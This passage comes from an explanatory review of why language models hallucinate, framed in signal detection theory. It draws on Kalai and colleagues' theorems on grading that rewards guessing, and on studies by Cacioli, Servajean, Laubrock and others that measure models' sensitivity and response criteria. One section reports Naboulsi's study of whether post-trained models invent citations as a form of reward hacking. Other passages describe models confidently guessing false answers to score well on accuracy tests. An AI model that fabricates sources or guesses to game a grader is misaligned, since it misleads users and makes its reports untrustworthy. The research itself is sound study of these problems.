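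If the asymmetry does exist in models, it changes how many false answers a liberal criterion produces. To answer 95% of the questions about real people, the unequal-variance observer described earlier has to answer 71% of those about invented people, while an equal-variance observer with the same area under its ROC curve has to answer 63%. The difference arises because many real but obscure people give the unequal-variance observer no more evidence than an invented name does. But if both observers are strict enough to answer only 7% of the questions about invented people, the unequal-variance observer answers 50% of the questions about real people and the other answers 43%. Unequal variance would therefore add false biographies in a model that tries to answer nearly everything, but it would help a model that answers only when its evidence is strong.

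## What next-token training and grading reward

Premise 3 of the hypothesis holds that next-token training gives a language model little knowledge of its own gaps and little reason to admit them. People often put this more loosely and say that a program trained to predict the next word has no mechanism for uncertainty. The loose version runs together three claims:

- the model cannot represent uncertainty;
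- the model has no reason to say "I don't know";
- the model's probabilities mix uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording.

Models can in fact represent uncertainty, and the way training teaches them to do so helps to explain why they so rarely admit it.

### Training rewards accurate probabilities

Researchers call the average of the −ln p penalties in next-token training the cross-entropy loss. Suppose that a certain phrase continues with "Bergen" in 70% of texts and with "Oslo" in the other 30%. A model that gives Bergen a probability of a pays, on average,

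−0.7 ln a − 0.3 ln(1 − a)

The average penalty is lowest at a = 0.7, where it equals 0.61. A model that gives Bergen a probability of 0.99 has an average penalty of 1.39, because it receives a penalty of 4.61 for each "Oslo". With any number of options, the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies.

Suppose a real person's birthday appears nowhere in the training text. Ignoring leap years and seasonal differences in births, the best prediction gives each date a probability of 1/365, for an average penalty of ln 365, or 5.90. A model that put 99% on one arbitrary date would have an average penalty of 10.47. Training therefore strongly discourages false certainty and favours a flat distribution, which accurately reflects that the date is unknown.

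The problem arises when the program has to write a date, because it draws one of the 365 possible dates and is wrong 99.7% of the time. Next-token training scores the model as a forecaster, on its whole probability distribution, and never scores the date it would have drawn.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in the autumn.

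Some base models do assign accurate probabilities to their answers. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the base model was well calibrated and became less so after reinforcement learning. This counts against the strongest reading of premise 3, on which a base model has no information about what it knows. But multiple-choice questions come with a short list of possible answers, so the result may not extend to open-ended questions, such as when someone was born.

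### The writer's ignorance and the model's

A model could avoid false dates by abstaining most of the time, but next-token training teaches it to abstain only as often as writers do. Suppose writers complete "Her birthday is" with a date 98% of the time and with "not recorded" 2%. For a person whose birthday it never saw, a perfectly fitted model abstains 2% of the time and gives a false date 97.7%.

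Always choosing the most probable next token would still produce a date, because the program picks one token at a time. "Not recorded" is more than seven times as probable as any single date, but a month with 31 days has a probability of about 8.3% as the first token, and "not" has only 2%. The program therefore starts with a month and then has to finish the date.

Adding abstentions to the training text would raise the 2%, but it would not teach the model to abstain on the facts it lacks. Writers say that a date is unknown when they don't know it themselves. An obituary writer has the date, while the model may have seen it once or never. By imitating writers, a model can learn that nobody knows when most medieval peasants were born, but not which twentieth-century birthdays are missing from its own parameters. The texts most like a biography of Edvin Tarrow are biographies of real glaciologists,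 written by people who knew their subjects.

### One fact in several wordings

Suppose a model puts all its probability for someone's birthday on 4 July, but splits it equally among the wordings "4 July", "July 4", "July 4th" and "the fourth of July", giving each 25%. A second model always writes dates in one format but gives 25% to each of four different dates. Both models spread their probability over strings in the same way, although only the first has learned the birthday.

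An experimenter who uses the probability of the written answer as the evidence, as Cacioli did, will therefore count some variation in wording as doubt about the answer. Adding up the probabilities of all wordings with the same meaning corrects this, giving 100% for the first model and 25% for the second. Drawing several answers and comparing their meanings estimates these totals. Kalai and colleagues avoid the problem in their theorem about birthdays by assuming that there is only one way to write each fact. They expect more hallucination without that assumption.

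### From judging answers to writing them

The birthday case is one example of a general result. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* version of the work, proves that a calibrated model that is poor at telling valid answers from errors must also write errors. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI.

The proof uses an imaginary test called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items are responses from the training text, which the theorem assumes to contain no errors. The other half are plausible wrong responses picked at random. To turn a language model into a test-taker, one looks up the probability the model gives to each response and counts it as a vote for "valid" if it exceeds a fixed threshold. The result is

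err ≥ 2·err_iiv − max|V|/min|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model writes an error when it answers a prompt.
- err_iiv is the share of Is-It-Valid items that the model misclassifies.
- |V| is the number of valid responses to a prompt, including "I don't know", and max|V| is the largest such number over all prompts.
- |E| is the number of plausible errors for a prompt, and min|E| is the smallest such number. The threshold for a "valid" vote is 1/min|E|.
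- δ is the gap between two shares: how often the model's own responses exceed the threshold, and how often responses in the training text do.

Is-It-Valid is a signal detection task in which valid responses are the signal and errors are the noise. Half the items are valid and half are errors, so 2·err_iiv equals the miss rate plus the false-alarm rate, or 1 − (H − FA). If the evidence followed the equal-variance model with a d′ of 1.5, no criterion could bring H − FA above 0.55. The model's error rate when generating text would then be at least 0.45 minus the two small terms.

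The proof deals with the two kinds of mistake separately, starting with false alarms, which are errors that the model generates with a probability above the threshold of 1/min|E|. Errors make up half the test and are spread over at least min|E| possibilities, so each accounts for at most 1/(2·min|E|) of the items for its prompt. The model's probability of generating a false alarm is therefore at least twice that error's share of the items.

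Misses are valid responses whose probability falls below the threshold. If they make up a share m of the training text, they add m/2 to err_iiv. The model's responses fall below the threshold at almost the same rate, within δ of m. Few of these can be valid, because a prompt has at most max|V| valid responses, each with a probability of at most 1/min|E|. The rest are errors. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

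For the unknown birthday there are 364 errors and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". If writers never abstain, the fitted model gives every date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364. No response exceeds the threshold, so the model misses both valid responses and raises no false alarms, which makes err_iiv ½ and δ 0. The lower bound on the error rate is then 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%, and the true error rate is 99.7%.

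A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, which is consistent with the theorem because the model's δ is so large. If writers abstain 2% of the time, δ is 0.98 and the bound falls below zero. Next-token training works against such a model. Kalai and colleagues consider multiplying all the probabilities above the threshold by a factor s, then rescaling the full set to sum to 1. They show that at s = 1 the slope of the average penalty has magnitude δ. If δ isn't zero, a small change in s would therefore lower the penalty, and training tends to make such changes. A base model that abstained more often than its training text would drift back toward the text's rate.

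This supports the part of premise 3 about incentives, but it does not support premise 1. The bound adds misses and false alarms with equal weight, so absence is no harder to detect than presence in this theory. It also assumes that prompts come from the same distribution as the training text. This assumption fits questions about real people with unrecorded birthdays better than questions about Tarrow, about whom no valid text exists. Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors where the assumption fails.

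### Facts that appear once

For birthdays and other arbitrary facts, where no pattern links one answer to the next, they derive a bound from the training text alone. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of prompts that appear with an answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples N. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The idea goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good. Suppose a birdwatcher has logged 1,000 birds, and 200 of them belong to species that appear in the log only once. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is then about 20%. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday statements in a training text concern people whose birthday appears once, about 20% of further birthday statements will concern people whose birthday never appeared. The errors come from those missing people, while the model may well have memorized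 the birthdays it saw once.

A singleton rate of 20% guarantees a hallucination rate of at least about 20% only when there is a lot of data. With a million examples and δ at zero, the correction terms reduce the guaranteed rate to about 8%. With a billion, it is 19%. Kalai and colleagues also give a nearly matching upper bound by describing an efficient, calibrated learner whose error rate hardly exceeds sr. For purely arbitrary facts, the singleton rate therefore roughly determines how often a calibrated model goes wrong.

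Models seldom err on the capitals of countries, which training text mentions often. Rarity explains made-up references less well. People list publications on personal pages, in CVs and in other papers, so few should appear only once in the training text, yet models have often invented them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks are worse than databases at storing titles. A model's design can also cause spelling errors. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials, probably because it receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, went through the letters and correctly counted one.

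The argument so far applies to base models. The 2025 preprint points out that a program never hallucinates if it answers a fixed list of questions from a database and says "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program isn't calibrated in the theorem's sense. Post-training can move a model toward this behavior, so we need another explanation for why finished assistants still hallucinate.

### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

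Kalai and colleagues attribute models' guessing to the way developers grade them. Most tests award one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right therefore earns 1/365 of a point on average. Whatever the test-taker believes, some guess has a higher expected score than abstaining.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten well-known tests in mid-2025, drawn from two popular leaderboards (HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard) and two stand-alone benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for an abstention, including GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and SWE-bench, in which a model repairs software. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate replies to real users on a ten-point scale. The suggested score is 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors,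 so an honest abstention may score below a hallucination.

Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, among questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 43% |

A leaderboard that ranked o4-mini and GPT-5-mini by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. The two models seem to contain about the same amount of knowledge. When prompted to make its best guess, GPT-5-mini answered almost every question and got 21.8% right.

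Those figures also allow a rough estimate of how well GPT-5-mini chooses when to abstain. If the questions it can answer are the 21.8% it got right when guessing, and its right answers under the ordinary prompt all came from that group, then it answered about 73% of the questions it could get right and 27% of the others. That gives a d′ of about 1.25 and a criterion close to neutral. The estimate is crude because the two sets of answers came from separate runs, but random abstentions would have given a d′ of zero.

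The argument is weakest in the step from testing to training. The survey shows how outsiders score finished models, and Kalai and colleagues infer that developers choose data, methods and final versions with those scores in mind. This is plausible, but they do not show how much of any model's guessing results from it. GPT-5-mini comes from the same industry, yet it abstained on most of the questions.

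### A penalty that sets the criterion

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −L. A model whose answer has a probability q of being right can expect q − (1 − q)L from giving it. That is more than zero when

q > L/(1 + L)

If t is the right-hand side, then L = t/(1 − t). With this penalty, answering is worthwhile only when confidence is above t. A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1, 75% a penalty of 3 (the 2025 preprint prints 2 by mistake), and 90% a penalty of 9. Ordinary accuracy has no penalty, so its threshold is zero. Awarding t points for an abstention and none for a wrong answer creates the same incentives.

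In signal detection terms, L is the penalty for a false alarm, and it enters the formula for the best criterion through β. The table applies that formula to the earlier model, with a d′ of 1.5 and nine real people for every invented one.

| Confidence threshold t | Penalty L | Best criterion c | Real people answered | Invented people answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none (always answer) | 100% | 100% |
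| 0.5 | 1 | −1.46 | 99% | 76% |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.73 | 93% | 49% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0 | 77% | 23% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 1.60 | 20% | 1% |

A developer who wants few invented biographies from this model has to give up many real ones, and only better evidence would change that.

The threshold t applies to a probability, which already takes the share of invented names into account, while c applies to the raw evidence. If half the names were invented, a t of 0.9 would require a c of 1.46 instead of 0. A model can follow the rule only if it can estimate q. To do that, it needs a self-model that includes some idea of how often it would know the answer to such a question, and the rule makes that self-model useful without providing it.

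Exam boards have long used such penalties, for example in India's JEE and NEET entrance exams and in older versions of the American SAT, and candidates know the rule before they start. Kalai and colleagues want the penalty written into each question for language models too, and existing benchmarks rescored accordingly. If the penalty isn't stated, either a cautious model or a bold one can score higher, depending on a number that neither was given. Experiments have since tested such scoring changes.

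### What true statements alone can teach

Next-token training shows a model what people write, but it doesn't label which unwritten statements are missing because they are false. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask whether a program could learn to detect hallucinations from true statements alone.

Their model has a list of possible worlds, each defined by the statements that are true in it. One of them is the actual world. A detector receives the actual world's true statements one at a time, in any order, and each eventually appears. The detector may also check whether a given statement is true in a given possible world, and whether the language model under examination would output that statement. After each step, the detector gives a verdict on whether the language model ever outputs a false statement.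 It succeeds if, from some point on, all its verdicts are right.

An endless numbered list of names shows the difficulty. In world 1 only the first person existed, in world 2 only the first two, and so on, and in one further world everybody on the list existed. The language model asserts that all of them did. If the detector keeps reading about only the first five people, it must eventually conclude that the others are invented, or it would fail in world 5. Then a text about the sixth person appears, and the detector reads about these six until it reaches the same conclusion, when a text about the seventh appears. If this goes on forever, everybody on the list existed and the language model was right, but the detector has wrongly flagged its claim infinitely often.

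E. Mark Gold used this kind of argument in 1967 to study how a learner could identify a language from examples of its sentences. Karbasi and colleagues prove that the two problems are equally hard. If a program can work out which world is the actual one, it can check the model's statements against that world. For the converse, imagine a working detector and treat every possible world in turn as if it were the output of a language model. True statements eventually rule out each world that lacks some of them. The detector rules out each world that contains falsehoods. The first world left on the list is the actual one. Since identification is impossible for most collections of worlds, so is detection. (Their own illustration, in which each world consists of the multiples of some whole number, is not an impossible case as they say it is. A detector could take the greatest common divisor of the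 numbers seen so far.)

Detection becomes possible when the detector is given labelled errors. If it receives every possible statement, marked true or false, it only has to check whether the language model would generate any marked false. Any false statement the model would generate eventually appears among those the detector receives. Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training with human feedback, in which people mark bad answers.

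The theorem closely resembles premise 1. In the list of names, a text about a person proves that they existed, but the lack of a text could mean either that they never existed or that the text hasn't arrived yet. Cornulier's dissymmetrical definition of knowing describes the same situation, and his solution would work here too. If the detector had a guarantee that every real person would appear within the first million texts, it could wait that long and then classify the remaining names as invented. The guarantee that every truth appears "eventually" sets no such limit. The detector lacks the knowledge described in premise 2 as a self-model.

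The theorem is much weaker evidence about actual language models. It concerns the worst case over unlimited time, where the detector must certify everything a model might ever say. Rating one biography as doubtful is an easier task. Real text also contains some negative statements, such as reports of hoaxes and corrections of myths, and a learner could use these as labels if they covered a wide enough range of claims. A model also doesn't need a detector to be truthful. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that, for any countable list of languages, a generator in this kind of setting can eventually produce only new, valid statements. Later work found that it may have to give up much of the variety of what could truthfully be said.

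Labelling errors would not fully solve the problem either. The Is-It-Valid test of Kalai and colleagues includes labelled errors, but a learner still cannot distinguish a birthday it hasn't seen from the 364 wrong dates, because it has a finite number of examples and birthdays follow no pattern it could learn. Labels could still teach it to say "I don't know" about obscure people.

### Does a transformer have anything to abstain with?

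Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive account. They argue that a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, never chooses to guess, because it has to produce a next token whatever the input. In their view, its probabilities reflect how densely the training text covered a topic, not knowledge or ignorance. An abstention is another pattern of text, which the model reproduces when the context resembles those where the pattern appeared in training. They conclude that changing rewards can only alter surface behavior, and that a fix has to come from outside the model. Their remedy, the Licensing Oracle, is a separate program that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and blocks those that fail. They report that it abstained with perfect precision.

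Much of this description is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Signal detection theory requires only that the evidence be higher on average for signals than for noise. The density of training text could meet that condition, since a model has usually been trained on more text about the things it can answer questions on. If training makes the words "I don't know" more probable where density is low, the model has a criterion, whether or not that counts as knowledge. GPT-5-mini's abstentions, which fell mostly on questions it would have got wrong, are hard to reconcile with the claim that a model has no basis for deciding when to abstain. The Licensing Oracle shows that an outside check is sufficient in the domains where it was tested, but not that one is necessary.

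There is also a mathematical argument that hallucination is inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which reviews explanations of hallucination, cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match a computable standard of truth on every input. The proof counts any departure from the one correct output as a hallucination, including an abstention, so it is compatible with the abstaining database of Kalai and colleagues. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, accordingly says that accuracy will never reach 100% but that hallucinations are not inevitable.

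### A place to keep facts

In *Language Without Propositions*, the philosopher Jakub Mácha (2026) attributes hallucination to how models store what they learn. He argues that truth and falsity belong to propositions, such as the claim that Windhoek is the capital of Namibia, while a language model represents meaning at the level of tokens. The model has no separate unit for that claim that somebody could find, mark as true or change on its own. Mácha calls this the truth representation problem and distinguishes it from the truth source problem, which is that neither training text nor users are a reliable source of truth. A model trained only on truths would still have the representation problem and, he thinks, would still make things up.

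Mácha's best evidence comes from attempts to edit models. In one experiment he cites, researchers corrected a model that had named Namibia as the capital of Namibia. Afterwards, the model was less likely to name Moscow as the capital of Russia. In a database, the two facts would be separate entries. He proposes giving atomic propositions their own place in a model's basic layer of vectors.

His account helps to explain why absence might be a special problem for neural networks. A database search for Tarrow returns an empty result, which a program can recognize. A neural network has no empty result, since every name produces some pattern of activity and some next token. But even an empty result shows only that the database has no entry for Tarrow. To conclude that Tarrow never existed, one has to know how complete the database is, just as the shopper has to know how well they can smell a durian.

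It is less clear whether models need propositions in Mácha's sense. To avoid writing false biographies, a model needs a quantity that tends to differ between names it can write about and names it can't, and a rule for using that quantity. This is a weaker requirement than a discrete unit for every truth. Researchers have tested for such signals by probing models' internal activity. Mácha considers a representation of truth necessary but not sufficient for avoiding hallucination.

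### Guesses that pay

Next-token training severely penalizes a confident wrong prediction. A base model "guesses" because it is imitating people who knew the answer, and only later training stages can reward the guess itself. The blogger Scott Alexander prefers to call hallucinations "shameless guesses". *Worth Reading* (2026) summarizes his argument as saying that training rewards right answers and does not penalize wrong ones, which is true of accuracy scores but not of next-token training.

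The word also suggests that the model has some sense that it is guessing. A commenter on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, doubted this and pointed to studies of human memory. Brain activity can differ between true and false recollections even when people endorse both equally. A system with a similar internal difference would have sensitivity that its answers don't reveal.

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested the idea of rewarded guessing in a preregistered study. Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. Here the stand-in is an answer that looks well sourced. Naboulsi asked twelve versions of openly available models, from base models to fully post-trained ones, 900 questions on law, science and medicine. Some questions had well-known sources, some had obscure ones, and some had none.

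The fabrication rate rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after post-training. Asking for citations raised it sharply in the post-trained models but lowered it in the three original base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points between the two groups. Compared with asking only for a longer answer, asking for citations added 28.4 points, or 12.6 under Naboulsi's preregistered analysis. A simple scoring model based only on surface features of citations, with no check that the works existed, scored the post-trained output higher 86% of the time, mainly because it contained more citations.

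Naboulsi predicted that if reward had taught the models to fabricate, post-training would raise fabrication most where it was most tempting. It didn't, even after three more models were added to the sample, and Naboulsi's conclusion is "possibly, but not proven". Post-trained models also follow instructions better, and a model that tries to supply citations whenever a user asks will invent some when it has none, even if no grader ever rewarded an invented one. In signal detection terms, post-training seems to have greatly lowered these models' threshold for answering. Testing whether the reward itself did this would require experiments that change only the reward during training.

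## Measurements of sensitivity and criterion in language models

A model that invents more citations after post-training may have become more prone to answer, worse at telling real works from invented ones, or both. A fabrication rate can't distinguish these changes, but several researchers have estimated sensitivity and criterion separately in language models. In their studies, the signal to be detected was a right answer, an AI-written text, a situation that calls for a tool, or an unsafe request. None of the researchers asked models about invented people, so the results bear on hallucination only indirectly.

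### Right answers as the signal

Cacioli registered the hypotheses and analyses of his first study, from March 2026, before he collected any data. He gave three small open models 8,000 factual questions, 5,000 from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions. Two of the models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, had gone through post-training. The third, Llama-3-8B-Base, was the base version of the Llama model. Each model answered every question at seven temperatures between 0.1 and 2.0, which gave 168,000 answers.

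Cacioli treated right answers as the signal and the average log-probability of an answer's tokens as the evidence. For example, an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 scores −0.51, the same as an answer of any length whose tokens all have a probability of 0.6. Without the averaging, long answers would score lower just for being long. Cacioli then divided the scale into 20 equal-width intervals and used them like the steps of a confidence rating.

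At temperature 1.0 on TriviaQA, a randomly chosen right answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 84% of the time for the base model, 77% for Llama-3-Instruct and 71% for Mistral. Chance would be 50%. The base model's probabilities therefore contain considerable information about which of its answers are right. This adds to the evidence from GPT-4 against the strongest form of premise 3.

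Raising the temperature changed both sensitivity and the criterion. Between the lowest and highest settings, the base model's criterion on TriviaQA rose from −2.51 to −1.43, and the area under its ROC curve grew from 0.75 to 0.86. Its accuracy fell from 59% to 34%, so the higher sensitivity did not come from greater knowledge. A higher temperature spreads out the log-probabilities, which moves those of right and wrong answers further apart. An instruction to be cautious also failed to change the criterion alone. It made the two instruct models refuse 8% to 11% of the questions, but it shifted the criterion by at most 0.11 and lowered sensitivity by 0.11 to 0.25.

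The two Llama models are the same model before and after post-training. At temperature 1.0 on TriviaQA, their sensitivities differed by only 0.055, but the instruct model had a more liberal criterion (c = −2.40, against −1.92 for the base model). Cacioli concludes that post-training mainly changes how a model responds, not how well it discriminates. The comparison was exploratory and used only one pair of models.

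"Liberal" also has an unusual meaning here, because the analysis does not treat abstaining as a response. The criterion c describes where a cut-off on the probability scale lies relative to the model's right and wrong answers, not a choice between answering and abstaining. If the variances were equal, about 96% of the instruct model's wrong answers would lie above the cut-off, compared with 88% of the base model's. That looks like overconfidence, but it does not show that the instruct model answers questions the base model would have declined.

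### Errors as probable as the truth

Cacioli also used forced decoding, which feeds the model a fixed answer token by token and records the probability the model gives each token. This let him compare the right answer with a wrong answer the model had written itself. Sensitivity was close to zero when the wrong answer was the model's own, and between 1.7 and 3.4 when it was drawn at random.

He infers that the models do have a signal of truth, but that the fluency of their own errors masks it. Differences in wording may cause part of the masking. The high values for random errors are also less impressive than they look, because a random wrong answer to a question about a composer might be the name of a river, which a model can reject without knowing who the composer was.

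In a multiple-choice test, the wrong answers were matched to the right one for subject and length to make them more plausible. With four options, Llama-3-Instruct chose correctly 97.5% of the time, Mistral 94.5% and the base model 80.4%. Cacioli recommends harder alternatives because these scores were so near the ceiling.

The finding that right answers usually score higher than wrong ones compares right answers to some questions with wrong answers to others, so it partly measures which questions are easy for the model. Forced decoding compares a model's wrong answer with the right answer to the same question. The two results are therefore compatible. A model can have some indication that it will get a question wrong, which would be enough for it to abstain, without having any indication of the right answer.

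### A slope that changed with the method

Premise 1 predicts z-ROC slopes below 1, as in many human detection tasks. Cacioli's first study found such slopes in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature. He compares this with human recognition memory, where the slope is typically about 0.80 because people store some words much better than others. In the same way, a model may have learned some facts thoroughly and others barely, so its right answers range from very probable to improbable. Its wrong answers are best guesses and cluster in the middle of that range.

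Later in the year, *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) reused these answers, added a fourth model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, for a total of 224,000 answers, and corrected the scoring. In the first study, a manual check had found that the automatic scorer rejected 30.1% of correct answers, often because the model had put the answer inside a longer sentence. The scorer had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, although Cacioli had assumed that the misses affected all conditions alike. With the new scoring, Mistral's accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 43% to 56%.

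The slopes changed too. The table gives them for TriviaQA at temperature 1.0. It also includes a second estimate of the same ratio from the first study, which Cacioli obtained by fitting the whole unequal-variance model to the data.

| Model | First study, slope | First study, fitted ratio | Second study, old scoring | Second study, new scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Instruct | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
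| Mistral-Instruct | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3-Base | 0.78 | 1.17 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Gemma-2-Instruct | not tested | not tested | 0.99 | 1.01 |

The new scoring explains little of the change, because the slopes had already moved under the old scoring. The more likely cause is how Cacioli divided the scale. In the second study, he used eight intervals, each with an equal share of the answers. Intervals of equal width put some boundaries far out in the tails, where there are few answers to count. The base model's fitted ratio was already above 1 in the first study.

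The choice of method also affected sensitivity. In the first study, Mistral had a higher d_a than Llama-3-Instruct (1.97 versus 1.39), although the area under its ROC curve was smaller. In the second study, Mistral had the lower d_a (1.12 versus 1.35).

Mistral and Llama-3-Instruct show the predicted asymmetry, Gemma-2 shows almost none, and the base model shows the reverse. This is weak support for premise 1, and even a reliable slope below 1 would not show that absence causes the asymmetry. In a human memory test, a new word is one that the person never studied. Here every question had an answer, and "noise" meant that the model got it wrong, whether it had never learned the fact or had failed to retrieve it. The wrong answers also have similar probabilities partly because the model tends to output answers to which it assigns high probability. All four models are small, so larger ones may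 behave differently, and Cacioli ran them in a compressed form that stores their parameters with less precision.

### How well confidence uses the evidence

In psychology, a type-1 judgement is about the world, and a type-2 judgement is about whether one's own answer is right. A type-2 hit is high confidence in a right answer, and a type-2 false alarm is high confidence in a wrong one. Type-2 sensitivity is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In his second study, Cacioli reclassifies his ROC curves as type 2 because they compare a model's right and wrong answers, rather than cases where something in the world is present or absent.

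The area under a type-2 curve is hard to compare across models, because confidence is more informative when the original task is easier. For example, an unbiased observer who makes perfect use of the evidence has a type-2 area of about 0.66 when d′ is 1 and 0.90 when d′ is 3. The area is larger in the second case because the evidence is better, even though the observer's self-knowledge is the same.

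A measure called meta-d′ corrects for this. Researchers first calculate d′ from the answers in a two-choice task, then count how often each level of confidence accompanied right and wrong answers. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce those counts. Dividing it by the actual d′ gives the M-ratio. If d′ is 2 and meta-d′ is 1.5, the M-ratio is 0.75, which means the confidence ratings reflect only part of the available evidence.

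*Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition*, an early application to language models by Wang, Wu and colleagues, used the gap between the two values instead of their ratio. It describes a lack of metacognition, or understanding of one's own thinking, as the essence of hallucination. In its tests, models with better metacognition were also better at abstaining from questions.

More recent measurements found some metacognitive sensitivity in language models. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 three two-choice tasks, with at least 10,000 sentences per task. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. After each answer, they rated their confidence from 1 to 5. M-ratios were 0.83–0.87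 for GPT-5, 0.65–0.71 for DeepSeek and 0.69–0.90 for Mistral, all below the ideal of 1 but well above zero.

Servajean and Servajean tested whether models could detect a deleted "the", a small case of detecting an absence. GPT-5 had a d′ of 2.84, more than twice that of DeepSeek (1.26) or Mistral (1.24). The study gives one M-ratio for both answers combined, so it does not show whether confidence was less reliable for answers that nothing was missing.

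Cacioli used the M-ratio in earlier versions of his second study but withdrew it. Meta-d′ requires a choice between two answers, which an open question such as "Who wrote this opera?" doesn't involve. If a researcher treats "right" and "wrong" as the two alternatives, d′ and meta-d′ come from the same table of correctness and confidence, so their ratio is close to 1 regardless of the model's self-knowledge.

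Cacioli instead measured the share of uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes. The base model was right on 48% of the TriviaQA questions, so whether a given answer was right was almost as uncertain as a coin toss. Knowing the log-probabilities removed 30% of that uncertainty. The figure was 26% for Llama-3-Instruct, 21% for Mistral and 15% for Gemma-2, although Gemma-2 had the highest accuracy. The models ranked in the same order by how much their accuracy rose when Cacioli excluded the answers with the lowest confidence, but with only four models, the rankings would match by chance one time in 24.

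The base model again did at least as well as its post-trained version. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that next-token training leaves a model without any self-knowledge. It is compatible with such training doing little to train the model to put that knowledge into words, since researchers read it from log-probabilities, which users don't see.

### Stating which error is costly

If models answer too readily because nobody has told them that errors matter, a warning about the risk of one type of error should move their criterion. Servajean and Servajean tested this with the same three tasks. Some prompts said that one of the two answers carried a high risk, some said the same about the other answer, and some mentioned no risk. The table shows how far c moved between the two warnings.

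| Task | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Mistral-Medium-2508 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | 1.56 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| Speech or writing | 2.21 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Deleted "the" | 2.20 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

All nine shifts were away from the risky answer. GPT-5's shifts were very large. In the speech-or-writing task, its criterion was −1.21 under one of the warnings. If its d′ stayed at 2.3, it would make the risky error on about 1% of the relevant sentences and the safe error on about 52%.

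Sensitivity (d′) did not change significantly in 19 of 27 comparisons between prompts. It clearly changed in four, and the other four were inconclusive. The largest change was 41%, for GPT-5 on the deleted-"the" task. A warning about risk can therefore affect how well a model does the task as well as which answer it favours.

These results count against the view that a language model's criterion is fixed. Cacioli's instruction to be cautious had much less effect, but he tested far smaller models and measured the probabilities of free answers instead of choices between two labels. Servajean and Servajean say that their work doesn't address hallucination, in which a model is confident despite being uncertain. Neither of the two answers in their task was an abstention, and a model that switches easily between "speech" and "writing" may still rarely answer "I don't know".

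### Stating how common the signal is

The best criterion also depends on how often signals occur. In *Represented but misread*, Jochen Laubrock told models how common the signal was and checked whether they adjusted their criterion by the right amount. He tested six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. The models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text, with AI-written texts as the signal. The evidence was the log-probability of the answer "AI" minus that of "human". Some prompts said 20% of the texts were AI-written, and others said 80%.

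Across 72 comparisons, the higher figure moved the criterion toward "AI" in 48 and left it unchanged in 24, where the model gave nearly every text the same answer at either figure. It also changed d′ by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. Laubrock could distinguish the change in d′ from zero in 28 comparisons. Among the 14 comparisons with enough variation in the answers for a fair test, the criterion moved reliably in all 14 and d′ in three.

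The criterion also depended heavily on details of the prompt. Swapping the order in which the question named the two options moved c by 0.78 on average. The OLMo 2 base model labeled 89% of a set of chat messages as AI-written with one order and none of them with the other.

An ideal observer who believed the stated shares would shift the log-odds of "AI" by the same amount for every text:

ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = ln 16 ≈ 2.77

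For a text that gave no clue either way, the probability of "AI" would rise from 20% to 80%, a log-odds shift of 2.77. The base models shifted by only 0.18 to 1.40, and the largest of these shifts corresponds to a rise from about 33% to 67%. After post-training, five of the six models shifted by 3.67 to 10.93, which is too far. The post-trained Gemma 3 4B shifted by 10.65, which would take the probability from about 0.5% to 99.5%. The sixth model, OLMo 3 Think, stayed at about 1.2.

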